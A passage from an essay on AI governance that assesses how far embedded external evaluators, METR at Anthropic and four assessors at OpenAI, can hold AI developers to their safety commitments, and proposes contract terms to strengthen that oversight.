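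Law is the hardest of these protections for a company to remove, though the Swiss case shows that a government can change the rules in a weekend. Law can also discourage ambitious promises, because if a statute punishes a developer for breaking its published framework, the developer's lawyers will want it to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep a document for regulators separate from their more ambitious voluntary policy. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing some of the requirements itself. Amodei now proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI research carried out by AI, and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

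### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, partly to check whether the company was keeping its commitments. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff of the bank they oversee. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

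OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. It described the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| What makes a commitment last | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see a breach | Yes, with access like an employee's | Partly, within an agreed scope |
| Another body must consent | No | No |
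| Overrides need public reasons | No, but METR can publish its findings, subject to redactions | No, but assessors can publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Rules take effect automatically | No | No |
| Law requires it | No | No |

Both arrangements mainly let outsiders see more, which is very useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants this kind of work, but the argument is sound. Many halt rules apply during training, and an evaluator who arrives just before release can't tell whether the company followed them.

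METR has also shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. Its finding about the July models appeared five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The finding may not have caused the declaration, because Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of its prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold. Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is a sensible compromise because readers at least learn when something important is missing.

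Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

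Anthropic's policy bars anyone from reviewing its risk reports if they have a financial interest in the company or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. It still allows reviewers who are friends with Anthropic's staff or share a kitchen with them at work. Such ties will be hard to avoid in a field this small, and barring everyone with friends at Anthropic might leave few people who could understand its models.

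The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has the legal power to give orders, and prompt corrective action sometimes obliges the supervisor to use it. METR can watch Anthropic break a rule and write about it. If the invented company had embedded evaluators, they would have known on Saturday night that the head of safety had stopped the run, and on Sunday that the chief executive had restarted it, but they could not have stopped it themselves. The run might have finished before they had written a report and the company had checked it for secrets.

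OpenAI's agreements with assessors have already fallen short of an earlier promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI presented its narrower agreements as fulfilling the industry's accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access, but if it doesn't, the pledge will be another commitment rewritten before it was due.

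The companies could make these arrangements much stronger without waiting for a law. A contract could run for two years and let Anthropic end METR's access early only with the trust's consent. It could also allow the evaluators to tell the board and the trust within an hour if they saw work continue despite a halt, and require that work to stop until the directors had answered. METR could also publish a short monthly statement confirming that its access had not changed. If the company restricted that access and forbade METR to discuss it, outsiders would notice when the next statement did not appear.
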